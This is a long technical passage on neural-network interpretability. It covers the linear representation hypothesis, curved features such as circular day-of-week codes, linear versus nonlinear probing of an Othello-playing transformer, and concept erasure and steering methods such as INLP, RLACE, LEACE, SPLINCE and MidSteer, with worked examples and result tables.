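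Suppose three features share two entries. Their vectors have length 1 and lie at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is $-0.5$. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto its vector gives 1. If feature 2 is also present with strength 1, the same projection gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, although the strength of feature 1 has not changed. A nonlinear decoder can correct for the overlap as long as no more than two features are present at once. The paper proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can achieve. Even with linear decoding, the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

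### The linear representation hypothesis

How much a linear probe misses depends on how networks usually store features. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store features as directions in activation space. It goes back to word embeddings, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gives nearly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man".

The early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis was mixed. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that a popular set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. They also found that the number of new papers using the hypothesis by name rose from two in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Many of these papers justify a linear method by assuming that the hypothesis is true, without testing it on the network in question.

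There is plenty of evidence that some features are linear. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places. Edits support some of these findings. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it steered the model towards writing about the bridge.

The strong version of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls a strong claim of this kind "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version is that some features are directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues point out that no experiment could refute the weak version, because its defenders could reply that any counterexample was not one of those features.

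They propose a claim that can fail. The researcher first fixes a network, a layer, a feature $y$, a set of data and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{loss}(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

For a claim that the network also uses the feature, they require an edit that changes the output to match.

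The theory behind the hypothesis also has gaps. A language model turns its last activation into probabilities with a linear map followed by a softmax, and mathematicians have shown that training such a model can promote linear structure in that activation. Their proofs don't cover the middle layers, where experiments find the clearest linear structure. Lee, Canby and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

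*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a theorem about when models share linear properties. Under certain conditions, if several models assign the same probabilities to text, a given linear property holds either in all of them or in none, so it can't be an accident of one training run.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, stretching the activations along one axis doesn't change what a linear probe can read, but it can change the angles between directions. Stretching can therefore falsify a claim that two features lie at right angles, but not a claim that a feature is linearly readable.

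The training data may also affect which features become linear. The survey by Lee, Canby and colleagues covers work by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who found linear relations between things that often appear together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals. They found no such relations for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

### Circles and other curved features

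Engels and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known counterexample to the strong version. They argued that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The survey lists GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B among the models with this structure.

To see what a linear probe would miss, place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, numbered from Monday as day 0 to Sunday as day 6. Day $k$ is then at

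$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\; \sin(2\pi k/7)\big).$$

A linear probe with one direction per day can classify every day correctly, because a straight line can separate any point on the circle from the other six. Perfect accuracy at classifying days would therefore not show that the days lie on a circle.

Treating the day as a quantity along one direction causes a problem, because Sunday is day 6 and Monday is day 0, yet they are neighbours on the circle. Even without noise, the best weighted sum of the two entries explains only about 66% of the variance in the day's number.

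Steering has the same problem. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is about $(-0.38, 0.78)$. Adding it to Thursday, at $(-0.90, 0.43)$, gives $(-1.28, 1.21)$, which is well outside the circle and still closer to Thursday than to any other day. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation, which adding a single vector cannot produce.

Other shapes cause different problems. The survey lists spirals that represent the numbers in addition problems in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. It also lists a concentric code for token position in a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. If a network encodes a value by distance from a centre, the points for one value surround the points for another. No straight line can separate them, so a linear probe cannot tell the two values apart.

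### A network that plays Othello

The most instructive case in the debate over linear and nonlinear probes is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change tiles far from the new disc.

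In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network trained only to continue sequences would form a representation of the process that generated them. They trained a transformer with eight layers and 512 entries per activation on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The input was only a list of moves, such as "D3, E3", without the board or the rules.

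The network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To check that the network hadn't just memorised games, another copy was trained on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of tiles at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Two-layer probes were wrong on as few as 1.7% of tiles on the trained network and at least 25.4% on the untrained one, so the low error did not come from the probe alone. They concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

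They also edited the board. To change a tile from white to black, they held the probe fixed and adjusted the activation $h$ by gradient descent, which moves it in small steps that lower the probe's loss:

$$h' = h - \alpha\, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{loss}(p(h), B')}{\partial h}$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probe's prediction, $B'$ is the board they wanted the activation to encode, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Attention can bring back information about the old board from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit at each later layer. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could reach that board.

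### Mine and yours

This looked like strong evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. According to Nanda, Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of networks, had predicted that the probe was combining simpler linear features, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

Nanda found the answer by studying individual neurons. One neuron in layer 5 appeared to respond when tile D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when the colours were reversed on even-numbered moves. The network predicts both players' moves, so this neuron was responding to which discs belonged to the player about to move.

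He therefore tried labelling each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the labels on the same network:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Two-layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
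| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

For an occupied tile, an exclusive-or relates the disc's color to whose disc it is. A disc is black when either the player to move is white or the disc belongs to the player to move, but not both. Nanda suspected that the two-layer probe had extracted these two features and combined them. A linear probe for black and white can't combine them this way, and the direction it needs reverses after every move. When he trained a linear probe only on moves by one player, it was almost perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's moves once he flipped its output.

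Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that fit this account. Some attended only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. The network was thus separating the moves by player before any probe was involved.

With the new labels, the researchers could edit the model's representation of the board using only addition. They turned one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding a multiple of that tile's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

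To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the edited board, took that many of the network's top choices, and added up the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average errors over 1,000 test cases were as follows:

| Edit | Flipping a disc's colour | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a vector from the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.02 |

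Each wrong move counts as two errors, an illegal move included and a legal move left out, so an average of 0.10 errors means about one wrong move in 20 cases.

The edits by gradient descent worked even though the probe's labels did not match the network's features. The two-bit example suggests why. Changing the answer to "is exactly one of them 1?" requires changing $a$ or $b$, so an edit through a nonlinear probe can succeed by changing the simpler features that determine the property. A successful edit therefore shows that the probe depends on something the network uses, but not that the network represents the property in the form the probe was trained to predict.

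The board explains only part of the network's play. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network also has simpler ways to find a legal move late in the game, when few empty tiles remain. Edits in this part of the game still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was using the board to some extent.

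### A readable board that made no difference

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller Othello networks and found that a linear probe could read the board even from a network with a single layer. The probe was about as accurate as one on the first layer of the eight-layer network, which was 90.8% accurate. The smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, still chose legal moves about 95% of the time.

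To test whether a network used the board state that the probe read, they compared two possible moves from the same position. They played one move, edited the activation so that the probe would read the board that the other move would have produced, and checked whether the network's output changed to match. In the one-layer networks, it did not. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game, and a network with four layers and one head gave similar results.

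The one-layer result may arise because the board becomes readable only after the last layer, when the only step left is a linear map from the activation to the move scores. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of tiles, which a weighted sum of tile states can't capture. If so, the network must have computed the legal moves in some other way, and the readable board could be a by-product.

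### Later work on the Othello network

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) estimates how much of the board a probe could predict without any representation of flipped discs. Its baseline uses only simple facts about the moves, such as who played on a tile and how long ago, and gets about 80% of tiles right. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below the baseline, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

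Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white reached only 89%, compared with 98.7% in the earlier work. He trained his probes on about 4,700 positions per tile, far fewer than the earlier researchers used. This was enough for a linear probe with suitable labels, but apparently not for a nonlinear probe that also had to learn the exclusive-or.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the board's layout and that the models' board features were very similar.

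The linear directions may themselves be part of a larger structure. A linear probe needs 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 tiles and three states, and nothing in the probe links the directions for neighbouring tiles. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector $r_s$ for each tile and one vector $f_c$ for each state. It uses a linear map to turn the activation into a matrix $B$, and scores each combination as

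$$r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

This probe used 52 numbers per tile and two per state. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. Plots of the tile vectors showed the rows and columns of the board. Edits based on this probe and edits based on linear directions both brought the errors close to zero.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also recovered the ordinary linear probes from their probe's parameters. They suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. The match was nearly perfect with 64 numbers per tile, but a probe that large can reproduce any set of linear probes for the board. The result with 52 numbers per tile is better evidence of shared structure, although the reduction is modest.

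How a network is trained also affects how readable the board is. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which the computation at each position is trained only to predict the next move, not to help with predictions at later positions. The board was much less readable in the myopic network. This fits the idea that networks store the board partly for later use, but the myopic network also trained less stably and was worse at the game, which could explain some of the difference.

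A probe's success at reading the board also does not guarantee that the network has learned the game as a player would understand it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that linear probes on the network trained on random games could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of rule violation. But they also cite a study by Vafa and colleagues in which an Othello network trained on championship games could predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board.

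### When a linear probe fails

The Othello case suggests starting with a linear probe, because it does the least computation of its own. If it fails and a nonlinear probe succeeds, the researcher should question the choice of labels before concluding that the network stores the property nonlinearly. One way to check is to split the data by something that might reverse the direction, such as whose turn it is, and train a linear probe on each part. If each probe works on its own part and fails on the other, the network probably stores a simpler feature than the one labeled.

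But if researchers can choose new labels after every failure, they can reconcile the linear representation hypothesis with almost any result. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

The labels "mine" and "yours" led to predictions that could have failed, so they were more than a convenient choice. Adding a vector might not have changed which moves the model predicted as legal, and the attention heads might not have separated the two players' moves. Renaming the days of the week, however, would not turn a rotation into the addition of one fixed vector, so a researcher who wants to move an activation from any day to the next has to work with the circle.

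## How is a concept removed from a network's activations?

The edits to the Othello network changed a tile from one value to another. Erasure instead aims to remove all information about the concept's value from the activation. Engineers want this for fairness, for example to prevent a program that screens job applications from using the applicant's gender. Researchers also use erasure to test whether a network depends on a concept. In both cases, the edit should leave the rest of the activation unchanged, which is harder than removing the concept.

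### Projecting out a probe's direction

The simplest method trains a linear probe with direction $w$ and removes the component of each activation along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

This is known as projecting out $w$. Since $w \cdot h'$ is always 0, the probe now gives every input the same score.

A newly trained probe can often still find the concept. Suppose activations have two entries and an overall mean of zero, and half of the inputs have the concept. The mean difference and covariance are

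$$v = (2, 0), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because the two entries covary, the least-squares linear probe subtracts some of the second from the first. Its direction, $\Sigma^{-1}v$, points along $(2,-1)$. Projecting out this direction sends the activation $(3,1)$ to $(1,2)$. It also shrinks the mean difference to $(0.4, 0.8)$, so a new probe along $(1,2)$ can still detect the concept.

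### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with this by repeating the projection. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project out the direction or directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project out its directions too.
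4. Stop when no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

At that point the activations are linearly guarded, which means that linear classifiers can no longer predict the concept from them.

"Null It Out" tested INLP on GloVe embeddings of words that lay far towards "he" or "she". A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Directions learned from data were more effective to remove than hand-picked ones. Removing ten learned directions cut accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten differences between hand-picked pairs, such as "woman" and "man", left it at 80.7%.

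But every round also removes other information. In the example above, a second round would project out $(1,2)$ and turn every activation into $(0,0)$. Activations in real networks have far more entries, so each round does less damage, but INLP may need dozens or hundreds of rounds.

INLP's extra projections can also make results misleading. After INLP, distances between the GloVe embeddings matched human judgements of word similarity more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, got the same improvement by adding random projections to a single targeted one, so removing gender did not cause it.

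### Removing the right direction

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the projection that would leave the next probe with as little as possible. They described erasure as a game between a linear predictor with weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that removes $k$ dimensions:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P}\; \sum_{n} \mathrm{loss}\big(y_n,\; \theta \cdot P h_n\big)$$

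RLACE alternates between small updates to the predictor that reduce the loss and small updates to the projection that increase it. Averages of projections are usually not projections, which makes the search difficult, so RLACE allows such averages during training.

When the predictor is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution. The direction to remove is the covariance between the activations and the concept, which generally differs from the regression's weights. In the two-entry example, the covariance direction is $(1,0)$, while the regression's weights are $(2,-1)$.

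They compared the methods on BERT's activations for short biographies labelled by gender and profession, after compressing each activation to 300 numbers:

| Edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Removing one direction with RLACE therefore erased all the gender information a linear classifier could find, and it did much less harm to the information about profession.

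For a concept with two values, Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed an even simpler method, mean projection. It projects out the difference between the two class means, $v$, so that both classes end up with the same average. On the GloVe embeddings, INLP needed 10 to 15 projections to achieve what mean projection did with one. They attribute this to INLP's usual classifier, a support vector machine, which places its boundary using the examples closest to the other class. The remaining examples have little influence on the direction, so the class averages may still differ after the projection.

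### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal averages are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness. Their argument applies to convex losses, including the one logistic regression uses. With a convex loss, the average loss over a set of predictions is at least as large as the loss of the average prediction.

For examples where the concept has value $k$, the average prediction of any linear predictor $Ah + b$ is $A\mu_k + b$, where $\mu_k$ is the average activation of those examples. If every class has the same average activation $\mu$, the average prediction is $A\mu + b$ for every class. The predictor's loss is therefore at least as large as the loss from always predicting $A\mu + b$, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. Conversely, if no linear predictor beats the best constant guess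 on the logistic regression loss, the average activations must be equal.

The same condition can be written using covariance. Let $Z_k$ be 1 when the concept has value $k$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_i, Z_k) = P(Z_k = 1)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[h_i \mid Z_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h_i]\big),$$

which is zero for every entry $i$ and value $k$ exactly when all the class averages equal the overall average.

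The guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. Suppose one class has the values $-1, -1, 2$ and the other has $1, 1, -2$. Both average 0, yet a threshold at 0 classifies four of the six correctly. Logistic regression wouldn't find this threshold, because the two outliers would add too much to its loss. This is why Haghighatkhah and colleagues could construct cases where outliers make mean projection fail, even though it always satisfies the condition in *LEACE*.

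### The smallest edit that works

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least. Let $\Sigma_{hZ}$ be the table of covariances between the activation's entries and the concept, and let $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$, where $+$ denotes an inverse that ignores directions without variance. The formula is

$$r(h) = h - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(h - \mu),$$

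where $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions spanned by $W\Sigma_{hZ}$. Reading from the right, LEACE subtracts the overall average and then whitens the result, which means rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two entries covary. It keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, undoes the whitening, and subtracts that part from the original activation.

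For a yes-or-no concept and an invertible covariance, the formula simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}\; v.$$

The fraction measures the concept along $\Sigma^{-1}v$, the direction of the best least-squares probe, but the edit moves the activation along the mean difference $v$. INLP uses the probe's direction for both steps.

In the two-entry example, $\Sigma^{-1}v = (4/3, -2/3)$. For the activation $(3,1)$, the numerator is $10/3$ and the denominator is $8/3$, so the fraction is 1.25 and

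$$r(3,1) = (3,1) - 1.25\,(2,0) = (0.5,\, 1).$$

Mean projection would give $(0,1)$, which discards the part of the first entry that can be predicted from the second. LEACE keeps that part by replacing the first entry with its best linear prediction from the second. This prediction is half the second entry, because the two entries have a covariance of 1 and the second has a variance of 2. A linear probe can't use the prediction to recover the class, because the second entry has the same average in both classes.

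| Edit | $(3,1)$ becomes | Mean difference left | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | $(1,2)$ | $(0.4, 0.8)$ | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | 4 |
| Mean projection | $(0,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | 2 |
| LEACE | $(0.5,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | 1.5 |

LEACE has the smallest average squared change among all edits that multiply the activation by a matrix, add a constant and leave no covariance with the concept. The same edit remains the best if some directions count more than others when measuring distance. An edit that uses each input's true label can make an even smaller change, but labels are usually unavailable when a network is in use. In the example, such an edit would subtract $(1,0)$ from activations with the concept and add $(1,0)$ to the others, for an average squared change of 1.

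### Experiments with LEACE

On BERT's activations for the biographies, LEACE was the only method to bring gender prediction down to chance with a small edit, though RLACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's true professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

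But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap grew back to 0.158. This may be because, as *Null It Out* suggests, a concept that is unreadable across a whole dataset can still be readable within a subset, such as the biographies of nurses.

They also erased part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia language models at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted LEACE at the first layer, passed the edited activations on, fitted it again at the next layer, and so on. Fitting all the layers on the unedited model might not have worked, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with SAL, a method that extends mean projection to concepts with many values, and with projections that removed random directions. The table gives the models' loss at predicting text,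 in bits per byte:

| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

Since LEACE and SAL both remove all linear information about part of speech, much of SAL's larger loss must come from damage to other information. LEACE probably did some of this damage too, because Pythia 12B ended up with a higher loss than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, which scores 2.66.

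LEACE can also make activations longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. At some layers, the activations grew until the computation broke down. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with SAL wherever the total variance would otherwise have increased.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear probe may still recover the concept after linear erasure. If the concept is the exclusive-or of two independent random bits, both classes already have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing and a two-layer probe still reads the concept perfectly. The same problem appeared in the experiments on GloVe embeddings, where a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP, 81.6% after mean projection and over 90% after RLACE. The RLACE paper therefore advises using linearly erased activations only as input to linear classifiers, such as a network's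 last layer.

When a concept is erased at an early layer, later layers can rebuild it. An MLP can turn information that was only nonlinearly readable into a direction. Attention can bring the concept back from tokens the edit missed, just as it could restore the old board in the Othello network. Concept scrubbing deals with this by erasing the concept again before every layer, but each extra edit risks more damage.

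### Attempts at nonlinear erasure

Early attempts trained the network against an adversary, a second model that learns to predict the concept while the network learns to make it fail. But the network can learn to make that adversary fail without removing the information. This happened in the RLACE paper's experiments with BERT, where the adversaries' accuracy fell almost to chance during training, but a fresh classifier then predicted gender with over 99% accuracy.

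Other methods edit the activations of a finished network. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adapts INLP to nonlinear probes. If $f(h)$ is the probe's score, with 0 meaning undecided, each activation moves to

$$h' = h - \frac{f(h)}{\lVert \nabla f(h) \rVert^2}\,\nabla f(h),$$

which is where the probe would be undecided if its boundary were flat nearby. The gradient $\nabla f(h)$ differs from one activation to the next, so the edit doesn't flatten the whole space along one direction.

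*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the RLACE game to kernels, which are similarity functions that let a linear method work with many nonlinear features. Belrose and colleagues report that edits fitted with one kernel do not protect well against other kernels. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to match the classes' whole distributions instead of only their averages. It still describes the general task as "largely an open problem".

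Stronger erasure usually removes more useful information along with the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, erase a concept gradually and track the loss in task performance. Their method preserved more performance than earlier methods at the same level of erasure. The loss was smaller for more capable models, whose activations keep different attributes better separated.

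Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published a method with a stronger theoretical basis in October 2026. An encoder $e$ turns each activation into an erased vector, and a decoder $d$ tries to rebuild the activation from that vector and the concept's value $c$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - d(e(h), c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(h), c),$$

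where the last term measures statistical dependence and, for suitable kernels, is zero only if the erased vector and the concept are independent. Because the decoder gets the concept for free, the encoder can leave it out and keep everything else. If reconstruction is perfect and the two are independent, no probe of any kind can recover the concept, and no other concept-free vector computed from the activation could keep more information.

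The same decoder can also steer the network. Given a different value of $c$, it produces an activation that has the new value but otherwise the same content.

The guarantee holds only under conditions that training may not reach. It also assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, and gender and profession rarely are independent. On the biographies, the method still kept more information about profession than Obliviator at the same level of gender leakage. But such comparisons measure leakage with particular probes, and a probe can miss information. After INLP, for example, one kind of nonlinear classifier predicted gender no better than chance, while the small neural network scored 85.0% on the same embeddings.

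Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can erase a concept so that no nonlinear probe can detect it, without serious damage, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form. Simai and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this because it describes what a successful edit would look like but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

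### Keeping information that a task needs

When a concept is correlated with a task, erasing it can remove information that the task needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) therefore adds a condition to LEACE. Its method, SPLINCE, finds the smallest edit that removes all covariance between the activations and the concept while exactly preserving the activations' covariance with a chosen task label.

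Suppose the average activations of the task's two classes differ by $(1,1)$ in the two-entry example. LEACE shrinks this difference to $(0.5,1)$. SPLINCE preserves it by replacing the first entry with the second, which sends $(3,1)$ to $(1,1)$. The average squared change to the activations is 2 with SPLINCE, compared with 1.5 with LEACE.

Holstege and colleagues proved that a new linear classifier trained without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after LEACE, SAL or SPLINCE, because all three remove the same directions and the classifier can compensate for how they rearrange the remaining ones. The choice of method matters when the classifier has a penalty or when the rest of the network stays fixed.

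They tested the fixed case by editing the last layer of Llama models that were completing sentences about people's jobs. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being male, while keeping facts, such as a waitress being female. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a word's stereotype or factual score rises by one unit. A value of 1 means the score has no influence.

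| Edit | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence than the other edits. But in Llama 2 7B it made that influence stronger than in the unedited model, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee the same behaviour. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in middle layers, where preserving the covariance can require large changes to the activations.

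*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) instead transforms the activations before erasure so that removing the concept interferes less with the task. Adding this step before existing erasure methods raised accuracy on the combination of task and concept with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 percentage points, with similar leakage.

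### From erasure to steering

A common form of steering subtracts an activation's projection onto the mean difference. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that this is equivalent to LEACE when the activations are already centred and whitened. On other activations, it still removes everything a linear probe could read about the concept, but it can change them more than necessary.

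Subtracting twice what LEACE subtracts reverses the concept's covariance with the activations instead of removing it. In the two-entry example, this sends $(3,1)$ to $(-2,1)$ and changes the mean difference to $(-2,0)$. The reversal applies to both classes, so an edit meant to turn horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses.

MidSteer avoids this by treating the source concept $Z_1$ and the target concept $Z_2$ separately. It makes the smallest edit that satisfies

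$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(h), Z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(h, Z_2),$$

so that the edited activations vary with "horse" in the way the originals varied with "motorcycle". If the target is a constant, the right side is zero and MidSteer becomes LEACE.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested the horse edit on the image generator SDXL, using an automatic score for how well a picture matches a word. Ordinary steering, doubled LEACE and MidSteer turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. On prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, the motorcycle score fell from 70.7 to 52.9 with ordinary steering and to 53.3 with doubled LEACE, but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

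MidSteer's results were less complete for an abstract concept. In a test meant to switch Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity to helpfulness, it reduced the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, more than the other methods did. The helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, so the edit suppressed toxicity without measurably adding helpfulness.

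## Does an edit made with a probe show that the network uses the concept?

A probe's accuracy can't show that the network uses a concept, so researchers edit the concept in the network's representation and check whether the output changes as expected. If it does, they infer that the network uses the concept. For example, changing the representation of a sentence's subject from singular to plural should change the predicted verb from "is" to "are".

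This inference has two premises: the edit changed the network's whole encoding of the concept (completeness), and it changed nothing else (edit selectivity).

An edit made with a probe can produce a false negative if it misses some of the entries that hold a concept, or a false positive if it also changes other concepts. Suppose an activation has three entries. The first two both hold the grammatical number of the subject, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the third holds the number of another noun. A probe may learn to use only the second entry while the network's verb depends only on the first. Flipping the second entry then changes the probe's output but not the verb, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the subject's number. If the verb instead depends only on the third entry, an edit that flips all three entries changes the verb, and a researcher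 could wrongly conclude that the network uses the subject's number.

### Erasing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time from BERT's last layer with INLP, which removes directions until no new linear classifier can predict the property. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. If that reduced accuracy as much, the experiment gave no evidence that BERT used the property.

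The experiment covered six properties. A dependency label is a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object, and a named-entity label marks names, such as those of people and places. In this version of the experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was about 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, random directions removed |
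|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity label | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing this property slightly improved BERT's word prediction, which shows that its final prediction step doesn't need the property. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of erasure (p = 0.87). However, six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance because each edit removed a different number of directions.

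The pattern of errors is better evidence of use than the overall loss of accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from BERT and had it predict a hidden word, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, and accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. We should expect this if the edit removed part of speech, because English has few determiners but thousands of nouns, so knowing the part of speech helps much more in predicting a determiner. In the sentences they inspected, the edited BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

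To check whether each edit removed only the intended property, the researchers restored that property by attaching a vector representing the correct label to each edited activation, then retrained the final prediction step. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for five properties but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so that edit had removed other information too. Recovered accuracy doesn't prove that an edit was selective, because the retrained step may learn to compensate for other damage.

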